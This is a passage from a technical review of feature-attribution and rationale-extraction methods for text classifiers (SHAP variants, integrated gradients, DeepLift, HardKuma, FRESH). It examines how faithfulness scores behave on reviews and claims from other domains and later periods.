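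The difference is easiest to see with a classifier that uses only one word. Suppose it gives "recommend" a weight of 2 and "highly" a weight of 0. In the background texts, 10 percent contain "recommend", but among those with "highly" the share is 80 percent. The expected score is 0.2 with neither word known, 1.6 once "highly" is known, and 2 once "recommend" is known. For a text with both words, the observational SHAP scores are

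$$a_{\text{recommend}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2 - 0.2) + (2 - 1.6)\big] = 1.1, \qquad a_{\text{highly}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.6 - 0.2) + (2 - 2)\big] = 0.7$$

The interventional scores are 1.8 and 0. If the two words were unrelated in another background, the observational scores would also be 1.8 and 0. Changing only the background can therefore make the observational version add "highly" to a highlight or drop it.

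Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input to the model, but observational SHAP still gave it importance because it correlates with the features that were. They note that this can help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive feature indirectly.

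*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the interventional or the observational version is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management. They object that the interventional one tests the model on combinations of values that never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

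Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. To illustrate the first aim, they took a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and set the features to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature of a linear model to its average changes the output by exactly the feature's interventional score.

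The second example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. The simulated response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the model fitted to it was of a type that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned credit to correlated genes that the model had not picked.

The interventional version is better suited to highlights meant to show which words a classifier used. However, its scores depend on how the model responds to texts that nobody would write.

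### A changed explanation for an unchanged patient

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) regard SHAP's dependence on background data as a flaw. They simulated three groups of patients with two measurements each, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the first dataset, everyone's outcome was $X_1 + 0.2X_2$. In the second, group C followed $X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$ instead. They explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both measurements were zero and the relation was the same in both datasets.

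SHAP gave both measurements positive importance in the first dataset. In the second, the score for $X_1$ rose and the score for $X_2$ became negative. LIME and the researchers' own method, VARSHAP, gave more consistent scores. The results were similar for neural networks trained on the data and for programs that applied the formulas directly, so the change in SHAP's scores didn't come from errors in training.

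The models for the two datasets agree near the patient but differ elsewhere, so the model is not strictly the same in both cases. This is like comparing a film model and a restaurant model that treat a particular sentence alike. Gajewski and colleagues also cite a proof that SHAP and integrated gradients can give arbitrarily different scores for two models that behave identically around an input.

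Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is supposed to explain. SHAP divides up the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. With the first formula, a patient whose measurements are both zero gets scores of $-\mu_1$ and $-0.2\mu_2$, which come entirely from the background averages. Such scores can reasonably change when the model's predictions for the other patients change, but they don't measure how the model responds to small changes in this patient's measurements.

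VARSHAP adds random noise to the measurements around the patient and scores each measurement by how much fixing its value reduces the variance of the output. The scores still depend on the training data, because the amount of noise is proportional to each feature's variance in the training set. For a linear model, the size of the score is $w_i^2$ times the variance of the noise. If the noise has the same variance as the feature, a word with a weight of 2 would score 0.08 if it occurred in 2 percent of the training texts and 0.96 if it occurred in 60 percent. SHAP would score the word higher in the 2 percent case. The case study couldn't reveal this dependence, because the second dataset changed group C's outcomes but not the measurements. VARSHAP was tested on images of digits and tables of measurements, not on text, so the word example is an extrapolation.

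### Explanations based on the data distribution

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, define an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, so a method may not use artificial inputs. LIME fails this test because it generates artificial neighbours of the input, and the usual form of SHAP fails because it combines values from different examples. For text, the objection is that a classifier trained on whole reviews can't be relied on to behave sensibly on a fragment like "Work and good".

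The paper's own method, DFAX, uses only a dataset and the model's predictions for it. It scores a feature by how much more typical its value is of examples with the predicted label than of other examples. For the presence of a word, the score is the share of texts with the predicted label that contain the word, minus the share of other texts that contain it. If "good" occurs in 40 percent of the texts that the model labels positive and in 10 percent of the others, it scores 0.30 for the positive label.

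Two classifiers that predict the same labels on the dataset therefore get identical DFAX scores, even if they use different words. A word that the model ignores can score highly because it often occurs beside a word that the model uses. A single model's scores can also change with the dataset. DFAX suits someone who wants to know what distinguishes the texts labelled positive, but it is a poor way to find out what two models learned.

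Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP serve another purpose, describing the model's behaviour over all possible inputs, but consider it of limited practical use. Their definition assumes that the explained text, the dataset and the training data all come from the same distribution. Applying a model trained on instrument reviews to a grocery review breaks that assumption, so the definition doesn't specify which dataset to use in that case.

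A related problem arises when the explanation tool is a trained network. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that describe a language model's internal activations as combinations of learned directions. The model stays fixed, but a different kind of text, such as another language, produces activations along directions that the tool did not learn to represent. These tools don't highlight words, but a highlighter trained on one domain could fail on another for the same reason.

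### Why integrated gradients agrees across models

With integrated gradients or input times gradient, models trained on different reviews shared more than half of their highlighted tokens, while with DeepLift the overlap was often little better than chance. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest this is because DeepLift measures importance relative to a reference input, which they think ties the scores closely to the individual model, normalises them and perhaps helps them generalise. But integrated gradients used the same all-zero reference in their study, so the reference alone can't explain the gap.

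Another possible explanation is that the models are all fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network. With an all-zero reference, the three methods have the same form:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot m_i$$

In input times gradient, the multiplier $m_i$ is the gradient. In integrated gradients, it is the average gradient along the path, and in DeepLift, it is a ratio of differences passed back through the network. The embedding $x_i$ starts out the same in every model. Fine-tuning probably changes it little, since Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT's weights at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate for the new classification layer. Every model's score for "sound" therefore contains nearly the same embedding as a factor.

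This factor can hide a difference between models. Suppose the embedding of "sound" is twice as long as that of "work", and that a word's score is this length times the strength of the model's response to the word. A model that responds 1.5 times as strongly to "work" as to "sound" would still give "sound" the higher score, and so would a model that responds more strongly to "sound". Both would highlight "sound", even though they respond more strongly to different words. Zafar, Donini and colleagues found that integrated gradients gives similar highlights for trained and untrained classification layers. Their finding fits this account, although their models shared the whole encoder and not just the embeddings.

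DeepLift also multiplies by the shared embeddings, so they can't be the full explanation. Its multipliers must differ more between models than gradients do. Attention may be one reason, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the text. DeepLift's ratio rule is meant for units with a single input, so its scores may depend on how the software divides credit between those quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues also describe two networks with equal outputs but different DeepLift scores, which shows that the scores can depend on how a network computes its output.

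The direction of the vectors also matters. If the multipliers in two models pointed in unrelated directions, $x_i \cdot m_i$ would have opposite signs in the two models about half the time, and the shared embeddings would produce little agreement between signed scores. The shared embeddings could produce a lot of agreement if the software used only the lengths of the vectors. If the software used signed scores and they still agree, the gradients must be similar, perhaps because the models share their other pretrained layers or because they learned similar things about sentiment.

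A second classifier predicted the label less well from the integrated gradients highlights than from the scaled attention highlights, even in-domain. This is evidence against the last possibility, that the agreement came mainly from sentiment words. That possibility is plausible because words like "good" matter in every domain, but it implies that the classifier should have predicted the label well from the integrated gradients highlights.

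Three experiments could separate these explanations:

1. Rank the tokens by the length of their embeddings alone, ignoring the model's output, and compare the result with the highlights. A large overlap would mean that the embeddings account for much of the agreement. Comparing the multipliers of the two models directly would show how much the gradients add.
2. Fine-tune copies of BERT that researchers pretrained separately from different random starting weights. If models with similar accuracy now agree much less, the shared starting point was responsible. If agreement stays high, the models probably learned to use the same words.
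3. Fine-tune one model on correct labels and another on randomly shuffled ones. Any agreement between them above chance can't come from learning the task.

Each experiment should include DeepLift, because an explanation of the gap has to account for the results on both sides. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not run these experiments, so the cause of the gap is still unknown. Until someone runs them, high agreement between two models under integrated gradients is weak evidence that they classify a text for the same reasons.

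### Selectors that learn what to highlight

A select-then-predict model needs no reference input to produce a highlight. One part of the model selects the tokens that another part receives. The selecting part is hard to train because keeping or dropping a token is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient.

HardKuma gets around this with a random gate for each token that can be fully closed, fully open or anywhere in between. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

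1. A network reads the whole text and outputs two positive numbers for each token, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$.
2. These numbers define a Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1. The program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and converts it into a value $k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/\beta_i}\big)^{1/\alpha_i}$.
3. It stretches the range slightly, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is the gate $z_i$.
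4. It multiplies the token's embedding by $z_i$ and passes the result to a second network, which predicts the label.

The third step makes exact zeros and ones possible. If $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are both 0.5, the gate is fully closed with a probability of 0.16 and fully open with a probability of 0.21. Because $z_i$ otherwise changes smoothly with $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, ordinary gradient methods can train both networks together. After training, the model no longer draws random numbers. It sets each gate to closed, open or partly open, whichever is most likely, and uses the average value for a partly open gate. Bastings and colleagues count every token with a gate above zero as selected, so a highlight can include tokens that reached the second network at reduced strength.

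Nothing so far stops the first network from selecting the whole text. The training objective therefore includes a target share of tokens $r$:

$$\max_{\lambda}\,\min_{\text{weights}}\; \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,(R - r)$$

where $R$ is the expected share of selected tokens. If the model selects too many, $\lambda$ rises and selection becomes more expensive. In tests on beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues got exactly the share they specified, 13 percent for a beer's look and 7 percent for its smell.

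*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a method that avoids joint training. A first classifier learns the task from complete texts. An attribution method then scores the tokens for its predictions, and an extractor keeps either the top-scoring tokens or the unbroken passage with the highest total score. A second classifier learns the task from these extracts alone. FRESH works with any attribution method, but the choice affects accuracy. On Treebank sentences cut to 20 percent of their tokens, the second classifier had a macro F1 of 0.81 with attention and 0.68 with gradients, compared with 0.90 for complete sentences.

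### The length of HardKuma's highlights

Chrysostomou and Aletras found that HardKuma selected 56.8 percent of the tokens in Treebank sentences when trained on the Treebank, but only 14.1 percent when trained on Yelp and 16.8 percent when trained on IMDB. For a sentence of 17 tokens, that is about ten tokens for the Treebank model and two or three for the others. They conclude that a model trained on a dataset that favours short highlights also selects short ones on other datasets.

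The lengths of the training texts may explain part of this. The IMDB and Yelp models select only 1.9 and 7.4 percent of the tokens in their own domains, but because those reviews are long, that is still about 5 and 11 tokens. A network that has learned to select a few words from a long review will probably keep little of a single sentence.

Part of the difference in length may come from the training settings. HardKuma is trained to highlight a target share of the text, and Chrysostomou and Aletras report that tuning this mechanism improved accuracy. If the targets differed between datasets, some of the difference would come from the researchers' choice of targets, not from the film or restaurant reviews themselves.

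Chance also has a large effect. The Treebank model's share varied widely between runs, while the standard deviation was 2.7 points for the IMDB model and 1.2 for the Yelp model. Jain and colleagues noticed that models of this kind tend to end up selecting either the whole text or nothing, so one or two runs that kept nearly everything could have raised the Treebank average considerably.

### Accuracy on other domains

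The table gives the macro F1 of HardKuma and FRESH on texts from other domains, averaged over five runs. Chrysostomou and Aletras built HardKuma from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and FRESH from BERT. The full-text columns give each type of network's score on the complete text.

| Trained on | Text from | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH, scaled attention | FRESH, DeepLift |
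|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 64.0 |
| Treebank | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 75.4 |
| IMDB | Treebank | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 | 70.1 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 79.4 |
| Yelp | Treebank | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 | 67.2 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| Digital music | Instruments | 54.2 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 57.4 |
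| Digital music | Pantry | 55.3 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 59.1 | 56.5 |
| Pantry | Digital music | 50.9 | 51.0 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| Pantry | Instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| Instruments | Digital music | 54.3 | 53.7 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| Instruments | Pantry | 61.1 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

HardKuma did not differ significantly from the full-text LSTM in nine of the twelve pairs. FRESH, with scaled attention or DeepLift, did not differ significantly from full-text BERT in five. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models can be about as accurate as full-text models in other domains, although for FRESH this depends heavily on the attribution method.

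A difference that isn't significant can still be large when results vary between runs. The HardKuma model trained on Treebank scored 6.2 points below the LSTM on IMDB reviews, but the difference was not significant because the standard deviation was 15.1. The results are compatible with a true loss of about 25 points. The IMDB model's smaller loss of 3.9 points on Treebank sentences was significant because its runs were more consistent. In another of the nine pairs, from IMDB to Yelp, HardKuma matched an LSTM that scored only 41.0 on a task with two equally common labels, where random guessing would give about 50.

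The Amazon results are more convincing. HardKuma is within 1.6 points of the LSTM in all six pairs, and its runs vary little. These are also the pairs in which the full-text classifiers do poorly.

The counts of nine and five don't show that HardKuma transfers better, because the two methods are held to different standards. FRESH usually scores higher. Chrysostomou and Aletras say it always does with scaled attention or DeepLift, but their figures include two exceptions. HardKuma scores 72.4 from Yelp to the Treebank, where FRESH scores at most 67.2, and 66.8 in-domain on digital music reviews, where FRESH scores 66.1.

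Highlight length in FRESH also varies between domains, because Chrysostomou and Aletras set it according to the texts they test on. An IMDB model trained on 2 percent extracts is given 20 percent of each Treebank sentence. With integrated gradients, the model scores 59.7 on IMDB and 70.7 on the Treebank, probably because the extracts are longer and not because it transfers better.

The duplicated scores for integrated gradients also weaken one of the study's conclusions about FRESH. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that integrated gradients works much better on IMDB with unbroken passages (82.5) than with separate tokens (59.7), but the 82.5 is one of the duplicates and matches DeepLift's score. Input times gradient, which usually behaves like integrated gradients, rises only from 59.8 to 62.7. The counts of nine and five don't depend on these entries.

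### What selection guarantees

Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction because the second classifier receives only the extract, so no other word can affect its prediction. This guarantee holds in any domain. It also holds for tokens picked at random, so it doesn't make a highlight informative.

Researchers usually take the second classifier's accuracy as evidence that a selection is informative, but an extract can allow accurate predictions without being well chosen. Jain and colleagues asked people to label film reviews from extracts of about 30 percent of the text. The participants labelled 92 percent correctly from FRESH's unbroken passages and 84 percent from passages chosen at random. In a long review, almost any passage of that length is enough to tell what the reviewer thought.

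The guarantee doesn't cover the words left out, either. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also requires that those words don't reveal the label. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, point out that select-then-predict models don't guarantee this. A selector can pass "sound good" to the predictor and leave out "Work great", which would have led to the same prediction.

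The selecting part also reads the whole text, so its choice of words can carry information that the words themselves don't. In an extreme case, it could select only "and" from every positive review and only "the" from every negative one. The second part would learn this code and predict the right labels. The highlight would show exactly what the second part received, but the evidence for the label would be in words that weren't highlighted. HardKuma trains both parts together, so they could in principle develop such a code. FRESH trains them separately, which makes such a code unlikely, but its extracts still depend on what the first classifier predicted.

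Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why it selected a passage or how the second classifier used it. The first gap matters most for comparisons between domains, because the training data influences the selection as well as the prediction. FRESH's highlight is faithful to the second classifier, but the attribution scores used to select it need not be faithful to the first. If someone wants to know why an existing model labelled "Work great and sound good" as positive, FRESH therefore gives an explanation that is guaranteed to be faithful only to a different model.

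## Whether faithfulness scores hold up on text from another domain or period

Researchers usually measure the faithfulness of highlights from a model already in use with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These scores are hard to interpret when the text comes from a domain or period that the model wasn't trained on.

### How the scores work

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted tokens are deleted, and sufficiency measures how much confidence remains when only those tokens are kept. Both use the probability of the label the model predicts for the complete text, even if that label is wrong. Let $p_{\text{full}}$ be this probability on the complete text, $p_{\text{without}}$ the probability after deleting the highlight, $p_{\text{only}}$ the probability on the highlight alone, and $p_{\text{blank}}$ the probability on a blank input of all-zero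 embeddings.

Chrysostomou and Aletras first calculate the sufficiency of the blank input:

$$S_0 = 1 - \max(0,\; p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}})$$

They then use it to normalise both scores:

$$\text{comp} = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{without}})}{1 - S_0}, \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1 - \max(0,\; p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{only}}) - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

In the usual case, the model is most confident on the complete text. The denominator is then $p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}$, and the scores simplify to

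$$\text{comp} = \frac{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{p_{\text{only}} - p_{\text{blank}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{blank}}}$$

The denominator is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on a blank input. Comprehensiveness is the share of this difference that is lost when the highlight is removed, and sufficiency is the share that the highlight provides by itself. Higher is better for both.

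Suppose a model gives its label a probability of 0.50 on a blank input and 0.95 on a review, and deleting the highlight lowers the 0.95 to 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33. If the model gives its label only 0.80 on another review, and deleting the highlight lowers that to 0.65, comprehensiveness is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50. The probability falls by the same amount, but the second score is higher because the model was less confident to begin with. Lower confidence reduces sufficiency, however. If keeping only the highlight lowers the probability by 0.15 in each case, sufficiency is 0.67 for the first review and 0.50 for the second.

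The blank input can affect the scores too. A model trained mostly on positive reviews might give "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a blank input. If it gave "positive" a probability of 0.95 on a review, a fall of 0.02 would score 0.40. The same model would give "negative" a low probability on a blank input, so an equal fall for a negative review would score far less. Average scores can therefore differ between two sets of reviews just because the model predicts "positive" more often in one of them.

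### Scores on other domains

Faithfulness scores often rose outside the training domain, although Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected highlights to become less faithful there, as predictions become less accurate. The table gives comprehensiveness for the film and restaurant models, averaged over highlights of 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the text. Each ratio is a method's score divided by the score for random highlights.

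| Trained on | Text from | Random | Scaled attention | Ratio | Integrated gradients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | Treebank | 0.19 | 0.39 | 2.1 | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| Treebank | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.54 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| Treebank | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.48 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.16 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| IMDB | Treebank | 0.27 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.21 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 0.26 | 1.2 |
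| Yelp | Yelp | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| Yelp | Treebank | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.8 | 0.24 | 1.3 |

For the IMDB model, random highlights have a faithfulness score of 0.16 on IMDB reviews and 0.27 on Treebank sentences. The score for integrated gradients rises less, from 0.24 to 0.33, so the increase doesn't show that its highlights are more faithful on the unfamiliar text. Scaled attention scores almost the same on both (0.48 and 0.46), but it falls from 3.0 times the random score to 1.7 times.

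Chrysostomou and Aletras call such increases misleading. They recommend relying on an attribution method in a new domain only if it scores above the random baseline, and treating a larger margin as a sign of greater faithfulness. Scaled attention passes this test in every combination of training and test domain, but other methods often fail. When the instrument model labels pantry reviews, random highlights have a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention. DeepLift also scores below random for the digital music and pantry models on reviews from their own domains, so failing the test doesn't necessarily mean that the domain has changed.

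The recommendation doesn't specify how to measure the margin, and the choice can affect the conclusion. For the digital music model, the faithfulness score of scaled attention is about 2.5 times the random baseline on both digital music and instrument reviews, but the difference between the two scores grows from 0.19 on digital music to 0.28 on instrument reviews. Faithfulness is therefore about the same in both domains when measured by the ratio, but higher on instrument reviews when measured by the difference.

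Even the ratio doesn't always drop when a model is tested outside its training domain. For the Treebank model, the scaled attention ratio rises from 2.1 on Treebank sentences to 2.3 on IMDB and Yelp reviews. All three models in the table have their lowest ratio on Treebank sentences and their highest on IMDB reviews, whichever domain they were trained on. Treebank sentences are also the shortest texts, averaging 17 tokens, and IMDB reviews the longest, averaging 241, with Yelp reviews between them at 154. All three Amazon models have their lowest ratio on Pantry reviews, the shortest of the Amazon reviews, though the differences are small.

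The type of text therefore seems to affect the ratio at least as much as whether the model was trained on it. Text length is a plausible reason. In a long review, a random highlight will usually miss the most important words, and even if it includes one, others remain. In a short sentence, a random highlight is more likely to include the only word that shows the sentiment.

### Why random deletions have more effect

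Lower confidence could explain the higher scores, but Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test this. Lower confidence would raise comprehensiveness and reduce sufficiency, even for random highlights. Their results are broadly consistent with this: outside the training domain, random highlights have higher comprehensiveness in ten of the twelve comparisons and lower sufficiency in eight.

Lower confidence seems to explain only part of the increase. The study reports each model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If this gap is entirely due to overconfidence, the IMDB model's average confidence is about 0.96 on IMDB reviews and 0.92 on Treebank sentences. If the blank probability is 0.50, this drop in confidence would raise comprehensiveness by about a tenth, taking the random score from 0.16 to about 0.18, but the actual score on Treebank sentences is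 0.27. This estimate is rough because the scores are averages over individual texts and the study doesn't report the blank probabilities.

Differences in text length can't be the whole explanation either, because random deletions affect the models differently even on the same texts. On IMDB reviews, random deletions score 0.16 with the IMDB model, 0.19 with the Yelp model and 0.23 with the Treebank model. A model may recognise fewer of the words that express sentiment in an unfamiliar domain, so removing one affects its prediction more.

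### Faithfulness scores and informative extracts

If sufficiency scores are right, a highlight with a high score should be enough to predict the label. Chrysostomou and Aletras checked this with FRESH, which trains a second classifier on the highlighted words alone. For each of the 18 combinations of training and test data, they correlated the attribution methods' faithfulness scores with the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

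Only four of the 36 correlations were significant, and most of those were for sufficiency. There is less reason to expect comprehensiveness to predict accuracy, since it measures what the model loses without the highlighted words, not how well a classifier can do with them. The test could easily miss a real relationship, because with five methods to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.9 to be significant.

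Sufficiency results also differ between the two groups of datasets. For the film and restaurant models, eight of the nine correlations lie between 0.36 and 0.97; the exception is −0.67, for the Yelp model on Treebank sentences. Eight of the nine Amazon correlations are 0.24 or lower, though the duplicated integrated gradients scores in the FRESH results may have distorted some of the Amazon figures. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that faithfulness scores can't serve as an early indicator of how well FRESH will perform.

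### Scores on later text

Zhao and colleagues asked whether faithfulness scores change when a model labels texts written after its training period. Besides the digital music reviews, they used news stories sorted by topic (AG News), two collections of claims for fact-checking (X-FACT and FactCheck), pantry reviews and Yelp reviews. For each dataset, they tested a fine-tuned BERT model on texts from its training period and on two later sets. For FactCheck, the training texts end in May 2019 and the two later sets end in May 2020 and July 2021.

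They computed highlights with eight attribution methods and divided each score by the random baseline for the same texts, so a value of 1 means a method did no better than random highlighting. The table gives the classifier's macro F1 and the comprehensiveness ratio for scaled attention in the training period and the two later periods.

| Dataset | F1, training period | F1, later | F1, latest | Ratio, training period | Ratio, later | Ratio, latest |
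|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
| X-FACT | 38.2 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.58 |
| FactCheck | 71.1 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 2.85 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Digital music | 69.3 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 2.71 | 2.63 | 2.52 |
| Pantry | 69.6 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| Yelp | 60.3 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 2.52 | 2.30 | 2.27 |

Zhao and colleagues expected the faithfulness scores to fall along with accuracy, since a well-calibrated model should be less confident when it makes more mistakes. On digital music reviews, F1 drops by 11 points but the faithfulness ratio falls only slightly. On AG News, the ratio rises a little as accuracy declines. On FactCheck, the ratio falls from 2.85 to about 1 even though the classifier is as accurate on later claims as on earlier ones, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

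They conclude that scaled attention beats the random baseline by a large margin in every setting, but their comprehensiveness figures for FactCheck contradict this. Sufficiency also drops there, from 2.80 times the random score to 1.15 and 1.26. The published scores are ratios, so they don't show whether scaled attention scored worse or random highlights scored better.

The other methods vary more. Input times gradient and integrated gradients score above the random baseline in most settings, while LIME and GradientSHAP generally do not. GradientSHAP's sufficiency is never above the baseline on later text, but it was no better on text from the training period. A change in the data explains little of this result or of DeepLift's low scores on Amazon reviews.

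Lists of frequently highlighted words show what changed in the texts. For FactCheck, scaled attention often highlights "web", "site" and "published" in claims from the training period, and "video", "social" and "post" in the latest ones. For Yelp, words such as "delicious" and "amazing" remain common, while "experience" and "pretty" appear more often in recent reviews. The classifier is the same in both periods, so the highlighted words probably changed because misinformation spreads differently and restaurant reviewers write about different things. A user who saw only the highlights might wrongly think someone had retrained the model.

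### Select-then-predict models on later text

Select-then-predict models handled later text about as well as models given the full text. On FactCheck, FRESH with scaled attention had a macro F1 of 71.8 on text from the training period and 74.2 on text from the latest period, close to BERT's scores on the full text. On digital music reviews, its score fell 13 points, compared with 11 for BERT.

HardKuma's results on later text depended on how well it had worked in the training period. It stayed within about two points of its full-text counterpart on digital music reviews in all three periods, but scored only about half as much on Yelp reviews throughout. SPECTRA, a similar model that selects tokens without randomness, also varied between datasets. Zhao and colleagues recommend using either model on later text only if it matches the full-text model in the training period. The length of HardKuma's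 highlights stayed about the same over time, at 18 to 19 percent of a digital music review, but had changed much more between domains.

The FRESH results conflict with the sufficiency scores. On AG News, DeepLift's highlights score lower on sufficiency than random ones and those from input times gradient score higher, yet FRESH classifiers are more accurate when trained on DeepLift's highlights. Zhao and colleagues then trained the FRESH classifier to predict the original model's labels instead of the correct ones. On later Yelp reviews, it matched about 80 percent of those labels with DeepLift's highlights and 55 percent with those from input times gradient.

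"On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations" concludes that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure on later text, and questions its use on text from the training period too. But FRESH and sufficiency test different things. FRESH's second classifier can learn to interpret extracts, while sufficiency uses the original classifier, which learned only from complete texts. An extract may contain enough information for FRESH's classifier and still be handled poorly by the original one. The conflict between FRESH and sufficiency results therefore doesn't show that either measurement is wrong.

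### Unnatural inputs

This kind of confusion can affect any score based on deleting words, as well as LIME and SHAP. If the model becomes less confident after "sound good" is deleted, it may have lost evidence or received an unfamiliar kind of input. Reviews from another domain are already unfamiliar, and deleting words makes them more so.

Comparison with random highlights helps, because they also leave fragments, but it doesn't remove the problem. Random deletions often take out words such as "and" or "the", while a good attribution method mostly takes out adjectives and verbs. The model may not handle the two resulting kinds of fragments equally well.

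An older remedy is to delete the highlighted parts from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity* that the positions of the gaps may then reveal the label. For example, if the highlights in negative reviews are usually near the end, the retrained model can learn to predict "negative" from a gap near the end. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each attribution method needs its own model. Neither Chrysostomou and Aletras nor Zhao and colleagues used retraining.

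F-Fidelity avoids the leak by making the gaps in training independent of any explanation:

1. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on texts with randomly deleted tokens, up to a fixed share $\beta$ of each text.
2. For the evaluation, it deletes randomly chosen tokens from the highlight and measures how much less often the copy predicts the correct label.
3. It repeats this with tokens from outside the highlight, whose deletion should have little effect if the highlight is good.

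The number of tokens deleted from a highlight of length $k$ in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\min(\alpha k,\; \beta n)$$

rounded down, where $\alpha$ is the share of the highlight that the experimenter wants to delete. In a review of 66 tokens with a highlight of 13, setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 would delete 10 tokens. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is 6. This keeps the number of missing tokens within the range that the copy encountered in training.

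To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from a standard attribution method and replaced increasing amounts of them with noise. A good faithfulness score should rank the noisier versions lower. In one image experiment, ordinary deletion scores ranked them almost in reverse order (a correlation of −0.81 with the correct ranking), while F-Fidelity's ranking had a correlation of 0.60.

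The ordinary scores had no such problem on text. Both approaches ranked the explanations almost perfectly for an LSTM trained on Treebank sentences and another trained on yes-or-no questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are often robust to missing words, and that simpler scores are preferable when they are. They suggest first testing how quickly a model's accuracy falls as words are removed at random.

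This offers only limited reassurance about texts from other domains, because all the test texts came from the model's own domain and telling a good explanation from pure noise is easier than comparing two reasonable ones. The experiment also ranked explanations of a single model on a single dataset, so it didn't test whether a score of 0.5 means the same thing on film reviews as on restaurant reviews. F-Fidelity wouldn't necessarily solve that problem, because incomplete restaurant reviews might still be out of distribution for a copy of the model fine-tuned on incomplete film reviews.

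### Training for robustness

A model's robustness can greatly affect its faithfulness scores. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) repeated the six-domain experiment with BERT models trained to be less sensitive to small changes in the input and to have attention that resembled their integrated gradients scores. For the IMDB model tested on its own domain, scaled attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.71, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary model.

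The random baseline was also more stable for the more robust model, rising from 0.17 on IMDB reviews to 0.21 on Treebank sentences, compared with a rise from 0.16 to 0.27 for the ordinary IMDB model. This supports the idea that part of the usual rise comes from fragile predictions rather than from any information about the model in the highlights.

On Treebank sentences, most of the improvement came from the robustness training. The comprehensiveness of scaled attention was 0.56 with the full method, 0.54 without the training on attention and 0.33 without the robustness training. But on instrument reviews, the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for the model trained on those reviews. The higher scores don't mean that the attribution methods explain the original model better, because the training produced a different model. The exact size of the changes is also uncertain,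 because Li and colleagues averaged over a slightly different set of highlight lengths than Chrysostomou and Aletras did.

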